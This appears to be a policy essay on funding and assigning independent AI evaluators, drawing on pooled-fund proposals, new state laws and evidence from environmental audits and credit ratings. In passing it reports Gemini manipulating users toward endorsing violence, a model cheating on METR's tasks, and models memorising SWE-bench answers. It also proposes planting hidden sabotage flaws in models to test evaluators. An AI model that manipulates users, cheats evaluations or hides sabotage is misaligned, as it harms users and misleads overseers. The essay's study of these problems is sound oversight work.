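The EU has sought outside help to enforce its AI safety standards. Founders Pledge, an organisation that directs philanthropic donations, says that the EU AI Office lacks the capacity to enforce the standards in its remit, and that the non-profits helping it need grants. One such grant, of $500,000, is for FAR.AI, a non-profit developing tests of manipulation for the office's consortium on the subject. FAR.AI had found that Google's Gemini would manipulate users into endorsing mass violence, although it refused direct requests for such content. Google then cut Gemini's compliance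 on those topics by over 50 percentage points. Founders Pledge raises money for this kind of work, so it has an interest in presenting the need as urgent, but its account suggests that donors are covering some of the costs of enforcing a public law.

### Making developers pay without letting them choose

Kalkar and colleagues think developers should pay for evaluation, because they create the risks, profit from the products and know more about both than anyone else. Donors can lose interest, and taxpayers would be paying another party's business costs. They see the harm in letting developers choose among evaluators. A developer that pays a compulsory fee into a common fund can't reward leniency, because someone else decides who gets the work. If they are right, evaluation could grow with the AI industry without depending on a few rich donors.

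Their proposal relies on independent verification organisations (IVOs), which assess AI systems once an oversight body has approved them for the work. The oversight body could be part of a government agency or a standalone institution. The proposal would work roughly as follows:

1. A law requires companies to pay an evaluation fee in advance. The fee reflects the expected work, including how much a company's models have changed and how complex the assessment is, and a sliding scale makes it affordable for smaller firms.
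2. A fund administrator collects the money. It operates under the body that decides which organisations qualify as IVOs, but has its own governance and no say in those decisions. Developers and evaluators have no role in running it, and a publicly accountable body approves its budget and fees.
3. IVOs bid for each evaluation by submitting a plan that sets out the question, the version of the system, the methods and the evidence they need. A committee whose members serve fixed terms checks that the plans are technically adequate before it compares their costs. The developer can object that an IVO has a conflict of interest or lacks a qualification, but it can't choose a replacement.
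4. The administrator pays the IVO at agreed milestones, such as finishing data collection, delivering evidence that others can inspect and submitting the final assessment. The IVO earns nothing extra for a favourable conclusion, or for finding more failures.
5. The fund keeps a reserve for repeat tests and for responding to incidents. Neither the companies that pay into the fund nor the original evaluator can veto that work.

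The proposal would also stop IVOs from selling advice to the companies they evaluate, much as American law stops auditors from selling certain other services to their audit clients. Otherwise, a developer that couldn't reward a lenient evaluator with another evaluation might reward it with a consulting contract.

Paying by milestone removes the reward for reporting good news, but it could encourage evaluators to stick too closely to their plans. An evaluator that noticed something strange halfway through would have to document and justify any change of plan, and the oversight body would have to review any budget increase, so some evaluators might not bother. Kalkar and colleagues try to prevent this by having the oversight body inspect a sample of finished work, with the results influencing who gets later assignments. Evaluators would still depend on repeat business, but from the administrator.

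In this unusual market, the law would guarantee demand for evaluations, but there would be one main buyer, which would compare prices. A secret method would be worth little because the company would have to justify it to the oversight body and hand over evidence for inspection. Good firms could probably earn a steady income, as they do in other public contracting, but it is hard to see how any would justify the valuations investors have recently put on Arena or Irregular.

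### Precedents for a pooled fund

There is better precedent for parts of this design than for the whole. Kalkar and colleagues model their compulsory fee on the one that American public companies pay to fund the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). But that fee pays for supervising auditors. The companies still choose and directly pay their own audit firms, which is the arrangement the proposed fund is supposed to prevent.

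American drug companies have helped pay for the Food and Drug Administration's review of their products since 1992. The reviewers work for the government, so the companies don't choose them. However, Congress has to renew the fees every five years, and before each renewal the agency negotiates its performance goals with the industry. A compulsory fee can therefore still give companies some influence, especially if the agency couldn't operate without the money.

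Britain's Financial Conduct Authority can require an independent review of a firm it regulates. Either the regulator or the firm appoints the reviewer, and the firm pays in both cases. Meta set up an irrevocable trust to finance its Oversight Board, which hears appeals against Meta's content decisions. The trust started with $130 million over six years, but the board relies on Meta to top it up. An experiment with environmental audits in the Indian state of Gujarat came closest to testing the full arrangement, in which auditors get both their assignments and their pay from a central pool.

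The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, has proposed a clearinghouse for AI, an intermediary that would match evaluators with companies. The history of credit ratings suggests that getting one adopted would be hard. In 2010 the US Senate voted 64 to 35 for an amendment by Senator Al Franken under which a board would have assigned the agency that gave a complex security, such as a bundle of mortgages, its first rating. The final Dodd-Frank Act called for a study of the idea. The Securities and Exchange Commission published its study in 2012 and never set up the board.

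Critics of the Franken plan worried that agencies with guaranteed assignments would have less reason to be accurate, and that investors would mistake an assigned rating for government approval. Both worries apply to AI evaluation. The first is perhaps less serious, because developers now reward evaluators at least partly for things other than accuracy. The second may be more serious, because the public knows very little about what an evaluation can show.

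Santeri Koivula and Alejandro Tlaie offered a simpler version in Tech Policy Press in 2025. Each frontier company would give an AI Assessment Fund 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, which was about $10 million to $50 million at the time. An independent non-profit would run the fund, choose and pay the assessors, and rotate them after they had worked with the same company for a set period. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, would bring together the first members and provide the initial funding. One company's contribution at the low end of that range would be nearly three-quarters of what METR received in 2024, so the fund could change the field substantially with only a few members.

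This fund could start without new legislation, which is its main advantage over the compulsory one. But members could leave if they disliked the findings, so the administrator would have a reason to keep them happy. The formula could also charge some of the most important developers too little. OpenAI and Anthropic have rented much of their computing power from cloud companies, and rent isn't capital spending, so Microsoft or Amazon might owe far more than the developer whose model the fund was testing. A levy on total spending to train and run models would be fairer, though harder to calculate.

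| Arrangement | Who pays | Who chooses the evaluator | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct contract, as at Apollo Research | The developer | The developer | The developer can hire someone else next time |
| Donations, as at METR | Donors, though developers give free model access | METR chooses its work, but the developer decides whether to cooperate | Donors are few and may share an outlook |
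| Government institute | Taxpayers | The government | Politics and limits on pay |
| AI Assessment Fund | Developers, voluntarily | An independent non-profit | Developers can leave |
| Kalkar and colleagues' fund | Developers, by law | A committee under the fund administrator | It needs new laws and several institutions that don't exist yet |

The two camps disagree less than it might seem. METR already takes public money, and a fee that developers must pay by law is hard to distinguish from a tax. METR could perhaps accept work from a fund built from such fees without weakening its rule, provided that developers had no say in how the administrator spent the money. Accepting money from a voluntary fund would be harder. Both camps' main disagreement is with evaluators and developers who think an ordinary contract with good safeguards is enough.

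### What the new laws say about payment

Legislators have mostly favored the ordinary contract, in which the developer hires the evaluator. Illinois has gone furthest in requiring outside checks, but under its SB 315 the developer still retains the auditor and so chooses who it is. The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have technical expertise in frontier AI safety. The annual audits will begin in January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

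Kalkar and colleagues report that auditors in Illinois must be "financially independent" of the developers, but developers can still pay them for audits. According to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, the law forbids any other financial interest between the auditor and the developer, and the payment can't depend on the results. "Financially independent" therefore means roughly what it means in American financial auditing, where the company pays the auditor an ordinary fee but other financial ties can compromise the auditor's independence.

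The rule still restricts who can audit. Goodfire, in which Anthropic invested $1 million, probably could not audit Anthropic. A consultancy that resells a developer's products might have to choose between that business and the audit. But neither condition McDermott describes limits how much of an auditor's income can come from one developer, or stops a developer from replacing an auditor that was too strict. The money also pays for an audit of compliance and internal controls, so accounting and consulting firms may gain more from the law than organisations that build tests of dangerous capabilities.

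California's governor approved SB 813 on 9 September 2026, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The law allows the state's Government Operations Agency to designate organisations as IVOs if they can show expertise, independence and documented methods. A California Assembly analysis of an earlier version suggests that the drafters had in mind work such as audits of compliance with state law and assessments against an "advanced safety standard". Developers do not have to hire an IVO, but any that want an IVO's approval will presumably choose one and pay it.

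A companion law, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1405* (2025), requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029. A register helps buyers find auditors and could help the state notice bad ones, but it doesn't change who pays them.

Connecticut's HB 5222 sets up a voluntary pilot in which the state can approve up to five independent verification organizations (IVOs) to assess AI systems against its own standards. A company that passes can use the result as "evidentiary support" in a civil case. This gives companies a reason, independent of public opinion, to pay for evaluation. It also makes a favourable result more valuable, so it is more important that companies can't choose the evaluator most likely to pass them.

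At the federal level, the FRONTIER AI Act, a bipartisan bill from July 2026, would require very large frontier developers to have IVOs licensed through the Department of Commerce assess them every six months. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft from June, would put CAISI in charge of licensing.

| Law or bill | Status | Must developers undergo evaluation? | Who approves evaluators |
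|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted July 2026 | Yes, an annual audit from 2028 | No named authority, but auditors must be competent and financially independent |
| California SB 813 | Enacted September 2026 | No | Government Operations Agency |
| California AB 1405 | Enacted September 2026 | No; auditors must register by 2029 | Government Operations Agency keeps the register |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Enacted May 2026 | No, a voluntary pilot | Department of Consumer Protection |
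| FRONTIER AI Act | Introduced July 2026 | Yes, every six months for the largest | Department of Commerce |

In their survey of these laws, Kalkar and colleagues describe no pooled fund and no authority that assigns evaluators to developers. Several of the laws have a public body decide who is qualified, which is useful but leaves most of the problem unsolved. If a state approves five evaluators and lets developers choose among them, a developer needs only one to be lenient, and the other four will see that leniency wins contracts.

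### Whether licensing would protect incumbents or weak methods

Approving evaluators might also do harm by protecting the first licence holders from competition. American regulators' recognition of a few credit rating agencies had that effect for decades, and a pilot limited to five IVOs could repeat it on a small scale. Applying for a licence takes time and money, which a large consultancy can spare more easily than a small laboratory. Established firms are also likely to help write the standards that later applicants have to meet.

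Fathom, the source of the Californian bill according to the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026), thinks incumbents could benefit even more if nobody organises the field. According to Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, a big company that needs an AI evaluation today calls one of a handful of recognised names. Shea Brown, who runs the assurance firm BABL AI, told Fathom that clients "can't really tell who's legitimate". Patrick Sullivan of the compliance firm A-LIGN said that people will always suspect bias in "a pay-for-play business", so an accreditor has to watch over the auditors. All three sell evaluations or promote laws about them, but they have a point, because a small, unknown firm might gain more from a licence than a famous one.

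Whether licensing protects incumbents depends largely on how hard the licence is to get. Kalkar and colleagues would scale the requirements to an IVO's size, grant approval for specific kinds of work, and set aside money for new entrants. An organisation that knows a lot about AI tutors in schools could then get approval to evaluate them without being able to test AI systems' hacking skills. With safeguards like these, the risk of protecting incumbents seems manageable. A fixed cap on the number of IVOs is harder to justify, except in a short pilot.

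The worry about weak methods is more serious. Brown told Fathom that there are no hard standards for what counts as sufficient testing. Chowdhury said she has to work out with every client what a good result would be. Kalkar and colleagues note that leading developers release a new model about every two months, much faster than most standards bodies could revise a rule. If a law had required evaluators to follow METR's standard practice of counting cheating as failure, GPT-5.6 Sol would have had an official time horizon of about 11.3 hours, and METR might have had no place to explain that it considered none of its estimates robust.

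A sensible compromise would be to license organisations before licensing methods. A regulator can already check whether an evaluator has competent staff, protects confidential information and avoids conflicts of interest, and rules on these won't go out of date with the next model. Kalkar and colleagues recommend a similar approach, phasing in requirements on methods as researchers validate them. Evaluators would have to disclose when no reliable method exists, and could report that the evidence was insufficient. Ohio's proposed HB 628 would go further by letting the state revoke an IVO's licence if its methods became obsolete.

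Weak methods do the most damage when a law rewards companies for passing. Under Connecticut's pilot, a company that passed a poor test could be better off in court than an equally careful company that had never taken one. The federal discussion draft would also protect IVOs from lawsuits except in cases of willful misconduct, so a merely careless evaluator would have little to fear. Fathom argues that unclear liability discourages people from becoming evaluators, which is probably true, but near-total immunity seems excessive. Brown wants specialised insurance for evaluators. This might keep people in the field with less risk to everyone else, because an insurer that had to pay for careless evaluations would charge careless evaluators more.

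## Whether payment by the evaluated party changes the findings

Illinois lets developers choose and pay their own auditors, whereas a compulsory fund would take both decisions away from them. A fund needs new laws and institutions, so it is worth creating only if payment by developers makes findings less accurate. Payment by the evaluated party often has this effect in other industries, and the size of the effect depends heavily on whether that party can choose the evaluator and whether anyone checks the evaluator's work.

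### When softening a result pays

Suppose an evaluator finds something alarming about a customer's model. If the evaluator softens the finding, it gains *g*, mostly through a better chance of keeping the customer. If someone discovers the softening, which happens with probability *q*, the evaluator loses *R*, the business that depends on its reputation. An evaluator that cared only about money would soften the finding whenever *g* was greater than *q* times *R*.

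*g* is much bigger when an evaluator has a few large customers. Suppose an evaluator's expected future profits are worth $30 million, softening a finding would raise its chance of keeping a large customer by 30 percentage points, and getting caught would destroy the business.

| Customers | Value of the customer in question | Gain from softening (*g*) | Softening pays if the chance of discovery is below |
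|---|---|---|---|
| 50 equal customers | $0.6 million | $0.18 million | 0.6% |
| 10 equal customers | $3 million | $0.9 million | 3% |
| 5 equal customers | $6 million | $1.8 million | 6% |
| One customer brings 60% of profits | $18 million | $5.4 million | 18% |

If the chance of discovery were 4%, the expected loss from softening the findings would be $1.2 million. That would be enough to make the evaluator with ten customers report honestly, but not the one with five. The result depends on the share of the business that comes from one customer, not on its total size, because a larger firm has proportionally more to gain and more to lose. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so an evaluator that specialises in their models will find it hard to reach the top rows of the table.

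The example also optimistically assumes that discovery would end the business. If the evaluator with five customers lost only a quarter of its business, it would gain from softening its findings even when the chance of discovery was as high as 24%. Keeping tests secret also makes discovery less likely, because outsiders can't repeat them.

The model is more useful for working out what a given rule would change than for predicting whether evaluators will cheat, since most of them care about things other than money. Assigning evaluators to developers lowers *g*, random rechecks raise *q*, and a licence that a regulator can revoke raises *R*.

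### Choosing among honest evaluators

A developer can get a flattering result even if every evaluator is honest. If it hires several evaluators whose results are right on average but contain random error, and publishes only the most favourable result, the public will mostly see errors that favour the developer. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the best of two results exceeds the true value by an average of 0.56 standard deviations, the best of three by 0.85, and the best of five by 1.16.

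For example, suppose that a model refuses 80% of dangerous requests, that a law requires 85%, and that each evaluator's estimate of the model's refusal rate has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points.

| Evaluators to choose from | Average excess, in standard deviations | Average published refusal rate | Chance of meeting the 85% standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 80.0% | 16% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 82.8% | 29% |
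| 3 | 0.85 | 84.2% | 40% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 85.8% | 58% |

With five evaluators to choose from, the developer would more often than not get a pass for a model that should fail, even if nobody lied or paid for a particular outcome. The ban on outcome-dependent payment, which almost everyone in this debate supports, therefore does not stop developers from shopping among evaluators.

In 2009, the economists Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp used this effect to explain inflated credit ratings. In their model, agencies report honestly, borrowers pick the best rating, and investors don't correct for that choice. When securities are complicated, agencies disagree more, so borrowers gain more from choosing among ratings. AI evaluations also leave a lot of room for disagreement. METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval of 5 to 40 hours. On a rough calculation, if three honest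 evaluators each had that much random error, the lowest of their estimates would typically be about 7 hours.

A 2012 model by Patrick Bolton, Xavier Freixas and Joel Shapiro includes rating agencies willing to inflate ratings and investors who trust them. In the model, two competing agencies can serve investors worse than one, because a borrower that dislikes the first agency's rating can try the second. The usual view that competition benefits customers doesn't apply to investors here, because the borrowers are the paying customers.

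A developer would rarely commission five full reports and withhold four. It could get some of the same effect more cheaply by asking evaluators about their methods before signing a contract, or by privately testing many variants of a model. Readers could correct for shopping if they knew how many evaluators the developer had approached, so a public register of commissioned evaluations would help. In 2005, medical journals began requiring clinical trials to be registered for a similar reason.

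Shared methods would also reduce the excess, because evaluators would disagree less. If flaws common to all evaluators accounted for three-quarters of the variance in their errors, the excess would be half as large. But those flaws would still affect every result.

### The Gujarat trial

The best evidence on the effects of changing these incentives comes from a two-year randomised trial of environmental audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran the trial with the state's pollution regulator and reported it in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

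Since 1996 Gujarat had required heavily polluting plants to hire an auditor each year to measure their emissions on three visits. The rules included several safeguards that people now propose for AI. Auditors needed recertification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off anyone who filed false reports. But the plant chose and paid the auditor. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the sample, cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

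The trial covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. About half of them entered a new system that differed from the old one in four ways:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central pool paid each auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Independent engineers returned without warning to recheck a random 20% of the readings, typically about ten days after the audit.
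- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how well their readings matched the rechecks. The least accurate quarter received 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half 52,500.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for suspended particles, an air pollutant. When the engineers rechecked, 59% of readings were over the limit. The auditors' figures clustered just below it, where they would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, about 29% of audit readings falsely showed compliance, and the new system cut that share by about 80%. Plants under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants.

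Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report that a reading met the standard at plants in the new system than at plants in the old one. This is strong evidence that the arrangement mattered, not just the honesty of particular auditors, and it should make people wary of choosing AI evaluators on character alone.

Duflo and colleagues couldn't separate the effects of the four changes because they introduced them as a package. They also doubt that the parts would work well alone. A plant that can't choose its auditor might still bribe one if nobody rechecks the readings, and rechecks do less good if auditors can win their next contract by being lenient. There is weaker evidence that paying for accuracy had an effect of its own, because reported pollution at the plants in the new system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations,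 relative to the other plants, when the bonuses began. But the researchers hadn't randomised the timing, so something else that changed that year could have caused the rise.

The trial therefore supports a pooled fund that assigns evaluators and has someone repeat a sample of their work. It provides much less support for a fund that only collects and distributes money.

### Competition among New York garages

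In New York, private garages test whether cars meet emissions standards. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examines whether garages with more competitors were more lenient, using about 28 million tests at 11,423 facilities between 2007 and 2010.

The state fixed the price of a test at about $27 in the New York City area and $11 elsewhere, so the fee alone can't have given garages much reason to be lenient. But a driver might spend over $2,000 a year on servicing and repairs, and drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same garage the next year. A rule that covered only the testing fee would have missed most of what a lenient garage stood to gain. Likewise, a rule that covered only the evaluation fee would miss most of what a lenient AI evaluator stood to gain if it hoped to sell the developer consulting work.

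Each additional competitor within 0.2 miles raised a car's chance of passing by 0.07 to 0.12 percentage points, depending on the statistical controls. Since only 7% of cars failed, this amounts to passing between one and two of every hundred cars that should have failed. Garages with several competitors nearby would pass more.

The researchers didn't decide where garages opened, so areas with more garages could also differ in other ways. However, Bennett and colleagues found the effect only where competition for customers would be expected to cause it. Facilities that tested their own company's vehicles, and so had no customers to lose, did not become more lenient when other garages were nearby. Competition had almost no effect on results for cars from 2001 onwards, whose tests were harder to manipulate, or for luxury cars, whose owners seldom switched garages. Differences between neighbourhoods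 could not easily explain all of this.

New garages responded to competition about four times as strongly as established ones. They couldn't attract customers with low prices, and most of those that closed had been testing cars for less than two years. Small AI evaluators trying to win a first contract from a frontier developer may be in a similar position. This is a drawback of licensing more evaluators while developers still choose their own, even though newcomers would reduce the advantage of famous firms.

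Leniency persisted despite enforcement. In 2010 the state carried out nearly 7,000 open and undercover checks, revoked 66 garages' licences and suspended another 109. Some garages evidently still found leniency worthwhile, even though they faced a more serious threat than any AI evaluator does today.

Pierce and Snyder found in *Discretion and manipulation by experts* that when a state tightened its emissions limits, more than half of the vehicles newly at risk of failing passed as soon as the rule changed. Regulators who set a fixed pass mark for AI models should expect similar pressure on any step that involves discretion. METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol would have risen from about 11 hours to 71 if METR had discarded the cheating attempts instead of counting them as failures, and an evaluator that wanted to please a customer could give respectable reasons for either choice.

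### What happened to bond ratings

Credit rating agencies provide the closest thing to a direct comparison of evaluators paid by different parties. Moody's began charging bond issuers in 1970, but S&P kept charging investors until July 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978.

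Before S&P began charging issuers, Moody's gave higher ratings than S&P. Afterward, S&P's ratings rose until the two agencies no longer differed. The average increase was about 20% of a rating category, as if one bond in five had moved up a full category, and it reduced the interest rate by roughly 0.1 percentage points. Ratings rose only for bonds on which S&P could expect a higher fee or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating. A general change in S&P's standards would probably have affected the other bonds too.

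Higher ratings aren't necessarily less accurate, though. An issuer that pays an agency may tell it more, and S&P might have been too pessimistic before. After the agencies began charging issuers, they became better at predicting defaults relative to agencies that investors paid, and their more optimistic ratings were associated with higher profits later. The switch changed the ratings, but whether it made them worse is disputed. AI evaluators could face the same trade-off, because a developer may share more with a contractor it pays than with an outsider.

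Evidence from modern loans is harder to explain this way. *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?* (Herpfer and Maturana, 2025) studies loans whose interest rates rise automatically when the borrower's rating falls. The contract sets the increases in advance, so the paper could calculate how much a downgrade would cost the borrower, which is also the agency's customer. Under Disney's $2.25 billion loan facility from 2005, a fall from A+ to A would have cost the company nothing, while a fall to A- could have cost it about $225,000 a year.

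Rating agencies seem to have favoured customers for whom a downgrade would be expensive. Herpfer and Maturana found that agencies were 26% less likely to downgrade a borrower in a given quarter when the cost of a downgrade was one standard deviation higher. The effect was stronger for the agencies' most profitable clients and when the agency's own rating determined the interest rate. Shopping for a lenient agency can't explain the result, because the study compared the same agency's treatment of the same borrower over time, after the borrower had chosen the agency. The same effect appeared among companies hit by a public fall in commodity prices, which had little bad news left to hide.

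The banks that made the loans apparently knew about this. They charged interest margins about 6% higher when the typical cost of a downgrade was one standard deviation higher, and they were more likely to sell those loans, but the investors who bought them didn't demand the same compensation. If AI evaluators become lenient, the developers paying them will probably also know first, while insurers, business customers and the public accept the results as reported.

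It is less clear whether competition lowers the quality of ratings. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, studied the growth of Fitch as a third major agency alongside S&P and Moody's. As competition from Fitch increased, the other two gave higher ratings, and their ratings became worse at predicting default and less closely related to bond yields. But Fitch did not gain customers at random, and it may have grown fastest where ratings were changing for other reasons.

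*Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality?* found that between 2000 and 2016, S&P and Moody's rated governments' debt higher after Fitch gained market share, but lower after DBRS, a smaller agency, did. DBRS seems to have been fairly lenient to win business, and regulatory pressure weakened agencies' tendency to inflate ratings for market share. A competitor's arrival therefore doesn't always make everyone more lenient. An established agency might try to stand out by being strict, which would be a sensible strategy for an AI evaluator with enough customers who value strictness.

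### Bias that nobody intends

In 2016, Jodi Short, Michael Toffel and Andrea Hugill published a study of nearly 17,000 audits of factories that supply multinational companies. The auditors looked for problems such as unsafe conditions and child labour, and they reported fewer violations when the factory paid for the audit than when the buyer did. Payment probably doesn't account for the whole difference, because who paid wasn't decided at random and buyers may prefer to pay for audits of suppliers they already distrust. Auditors also reported fewer violations when they had visited the same factory before, and when the team had less experience or training.

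A calculation about *g* and *qR* doesn't easily account for familiarity and inexperience. Max Bazerman, George Loewenstein and Don Moore argued in 2002 that most biased audits are not deliberate. An auditor who works closely with a client starts to see ambiguous evidence as the client does, and sincerely believes the favourable interpretation. In an experiment published in 2010, Moore, Lloyd Tanlu and Bazerman had participants make judgements while associated with someone who had a stake in the answer. The judgements favoured that person's interests, even when participants had a clear incentive to be objective. Their private judgements were biased in the same direction as their public ones, so they apparently believed what they said.

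The auditors in Gujarat seem to have been more calculating. They reported different things under two payment systems at the same time. Duflo and colleagues saw their trial partly as a test of whether better incentives could overcome auditors' ties to clients, and found that they largely could. But an auditor either takes a pollution reading or makes it up, which leaves little room for sincere misinterpretation. AI evaluators have to decide whether a model's strange reasoning shows deception or confusion, and whether a safeguard's failures are serious, so unintended bias probably matters more in their work.

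This makes integrity rules less effective, because an evaluator who believes a favourable interpretation won't see a conflict to manage. Two inexpensive measures would help. Staff who don't know which developer made the model could score some of the results, though an experienced reviewer might recognise a model from its style. Evaluators could also write down before the test what they would count as a bad result.

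Refusing fees doesn't fully solve the problem either. An unpaid evaluator who works inside a developer for months will get to know the staff and hear their explanations every day. Even METR has a *g* in the earlier model, which is the value of keeping its free access to developers' AI models. That is probably a weaker temptation than a fee.

### When reputation is enough

Rating agencies have long replied that their reputation keeps them honest. *An empirical analysis of changes in the relative timeliness* summarises their argument that an agency's business depends too much on investors' confidence for any single fee to be worth risking it. In the model's terms, this means *R* is far larger than *g*.

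This argument is reasonable and probably explains why most ratings are informative. But it holds only if people find out about bad ratings and can punish the agency for them. Bond investors can at least see which companies default. Even so, the three big agencies kept their dominance after their mortgage ratings collapsed. Herpfer and Maturana found no improvement after S&P and Moody's settled with the US government over those ratings, although both agencies had renewed their commitment to quality as part of the settlements.

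Reputation also protects accuracy only if the people who care about accuracy control the money. In Gujarat, an auditor known to be lenient would attract more plants, so the reputation that won customers was a bad one to the regulator. The difference in customers also helps explain why public distrust ruined Arthur Andersen but has done Irregular little visible harm.

The evaluator's owners also need to be patient. After the 2008 financial crisis, Moody's employees testified that the culture had changed once the company went public, and that managers wanted them to focus on revenue and market share. Venture investors who have paid 31 times Arena's annualised revenue will want fast growth, which makes the next contract more important than the company's reputation in ten years. A non-profit doesn't face this pressure, and a profitable private firm with no plans to sell itself might not either.

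Having the users of an evaluation pay for it only partly solves the problem. It rewards accuracy when users want the truth, but they sometimes want reassurance. According to *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018), ratings that investors pay for can be biased towards the position the client already holds, although scrutiny from sophisticated investors reduces the bias. A bank that has spent millions building its systems around one AI model might prefer not to hear that the model is unsafe. An insurer that hasn't yet sold a policy would have less reason to avoid bad news, because it can still refuse the business.

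### What carries over to AI evaluation

All of this evidence comes from outside AI, but the conditions that made leniency profitable also exist in AI evaluation. A few customers choose their evaluators and return with each new release. Kalkar and colleagues say that independent evaluation relies on the goodwill of a small group of companies, and the mapping of 75 system cards found cases in which a developer funds one of its own evaluators. Outsiders would also struggle to notice leniency because, as Brundage and colleagues point out, public information rarely shows whether anyone softened or withheld a negative finding.

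I would expect the direction of the effect to carry over but not its size.

The plants in Gujarat wanted a certificate and didn't care about the readings behind it. AI developers often do want to know what is wrong with their models, because a hidden flaw can cause an expensive incident or help a hacker. An evaluator that hid such a flaw from the developer would be failing its own customer. The pressure to soften findings is therefore likely to affect mostly the published version, so a reader should trust a public summary less than a developer should trust its private report.

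A driver only wants a car to pass its test, but a developer may want both to advertise a model's skill at finding software vulnerabilities and to reassure regulators that the model is not dangerous. A biased evaluator could report high scores and play down what they mean, which a check of the scores alone would miss.

Having more evaluators would help only if someone other than the developer assigned the work, because whoever assigned it could then stop using firms that did badly.

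AI evaluations could be easier to recheck than Gujarat's factory audits. A factory's emissions change from day to day, so even an honest audit can differ from a recheck. If a developer keeps an exact copy of a model and gives a second evaluator access, that evaluator can run the same test many times to average out the randomness in the model's answers. Written conclusions are harder to recheck, but another team could read the same transcripts and reach its own view before seeing the first report.

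### How to test AI evaluators directly

A trial modelled on the one in Gujarat could measure the effect in AI. To know the right answers in advance, researchers could train models with hidden flaws, such as a tendency to sabotage certain tasks, and mix them with ordinary models. They would then randomly assign evaluations to three groups. In the first, the developer would choose and pay the evaluator and decide whether to rehire it. In the second, an administrator would assign the evaluator and pay it a flat fee. The third would add random rechecks to the second arrangement, so that the trial could separate the effect of rechecks from that of assignment and payment by an administrator. Duflo and colleagues had to test these changes together.

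The main outcome would be how often evaluators failed to report a planted flaw. The researchers should also compare each evaluator's raw results, private report and public summary to see where it softened any findings. The evaluators would have to believe that future contracts were at stake, so the developers would need to offer real ones.

If the effect were as large as in Gujarat, where false reports fell from about 29% to 5%, the trial would need roughly 37 evaluations of flawed models in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. If better arrangements reduced the rate only from 29% to 17%, it would need about 190 in each group. Both figures assume that the evaluations are statistically independent, which is unrealistic because the field has only a few dozen organisations and each would have to do several. If a trial found no effect, the reason could easily be that it was too small.

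In a cheaper experiment, researchers would give many individual evaluators the same transcripts, tell some that the developer had commissioned the work and others that a regulator had, and ask each for a written conclusion. This would measure bias in interpretation, including unintended bias, but not the effect of hoping for another contract. Participants would only need to be able to read transcripts, and such people are much easier to find than organisations that can test a frontier model.

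Researchers could also look for a natural comparison like S&P's switch in 1974. Apollo Research generally charges a market fee and METR takes no fee, and both are now working inside OpenAI. If they assessed the same model for the same risk, METR's findings could serve as a benchmark for Apollo's, as Moody's ratings did for S&P's. One pair of reports would prove little, since the two organisations differ in much more than how they are paid. But if Apollo were later paid from a pooled fund while METR's funding stayed the same, a change in the gap between their findings would be some evidence that payment affects them.

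## Whether secret tests are more trustworthy than public ones

Engineers in Gujarat could recheck an auditor's reading by measuring the same chimney again, but outsiders can't recheck an AI evaluation if its owner keeps the questions secret. Many evaluators do so because developers that have seen the questions can train on them, which makes the results less trustworthy. Publishing some questions would also help people do harm. But secrecy means that only the owner can look for mistakes in the test, and the owner can show it to some developers and not others.

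### How test questions get into training data

Developers train models on huge amounts of text and code from the internet, so any downloadable test may end up in the training data. Researchers call this contamination, and it inflates scores because the model can reproduce an answer from its training data instead of working it out.

Some of the clearest evidence concerns SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems that OpenAI released in August 2024. Each problem comes from a bug report in one of 12 open-source projects. The model is given the report and the code from before the fix, and it passes if its own fix satisfies tests it isn't shown. The reports, tests and original fixes are all public.

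OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a test for contamination in which GPT-5 prompted three other models about every problem: a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. GPT-5 had the answers and 15 turns to draw details out of each model. A judge model rated how much specific information each model returned, and another judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed the answer. All three models reproduced the original fix or the exact wording of the problem for some tasks. Gemini did so when given only a task's identification number.

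This proves that the models were trained on some of the problems, but not how much that raised their scores. A rough estimate is possible from 31 tasks that GPT-5.2 solved even though OpenAI had identified them as almost impossible. The tests for one of them required a parameter that the problem never clearly asked for, and the model's reasoning included information about that parameter from the project's later history. The 31 tasks are worth 6.2 percentage points, while the best overall score had risen by only 6 points in the previous six months. If memory explains most of the 31, contamination could have added about as many points as half a year of apparent progress. The true figure could be lower, because the model may have guessed some answers, or higher, because memory may also have helped with easier tasks.

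Researchers can measure the effect of contamination more directly by writing new questions of the same difficulty. In 2024 Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI wrote over a thousand new school arithmetic problems to match GSM8K, a popular public test. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, but the leading developers' models showed little or no drop. So contamination can be widespread without much affecting a particular score.

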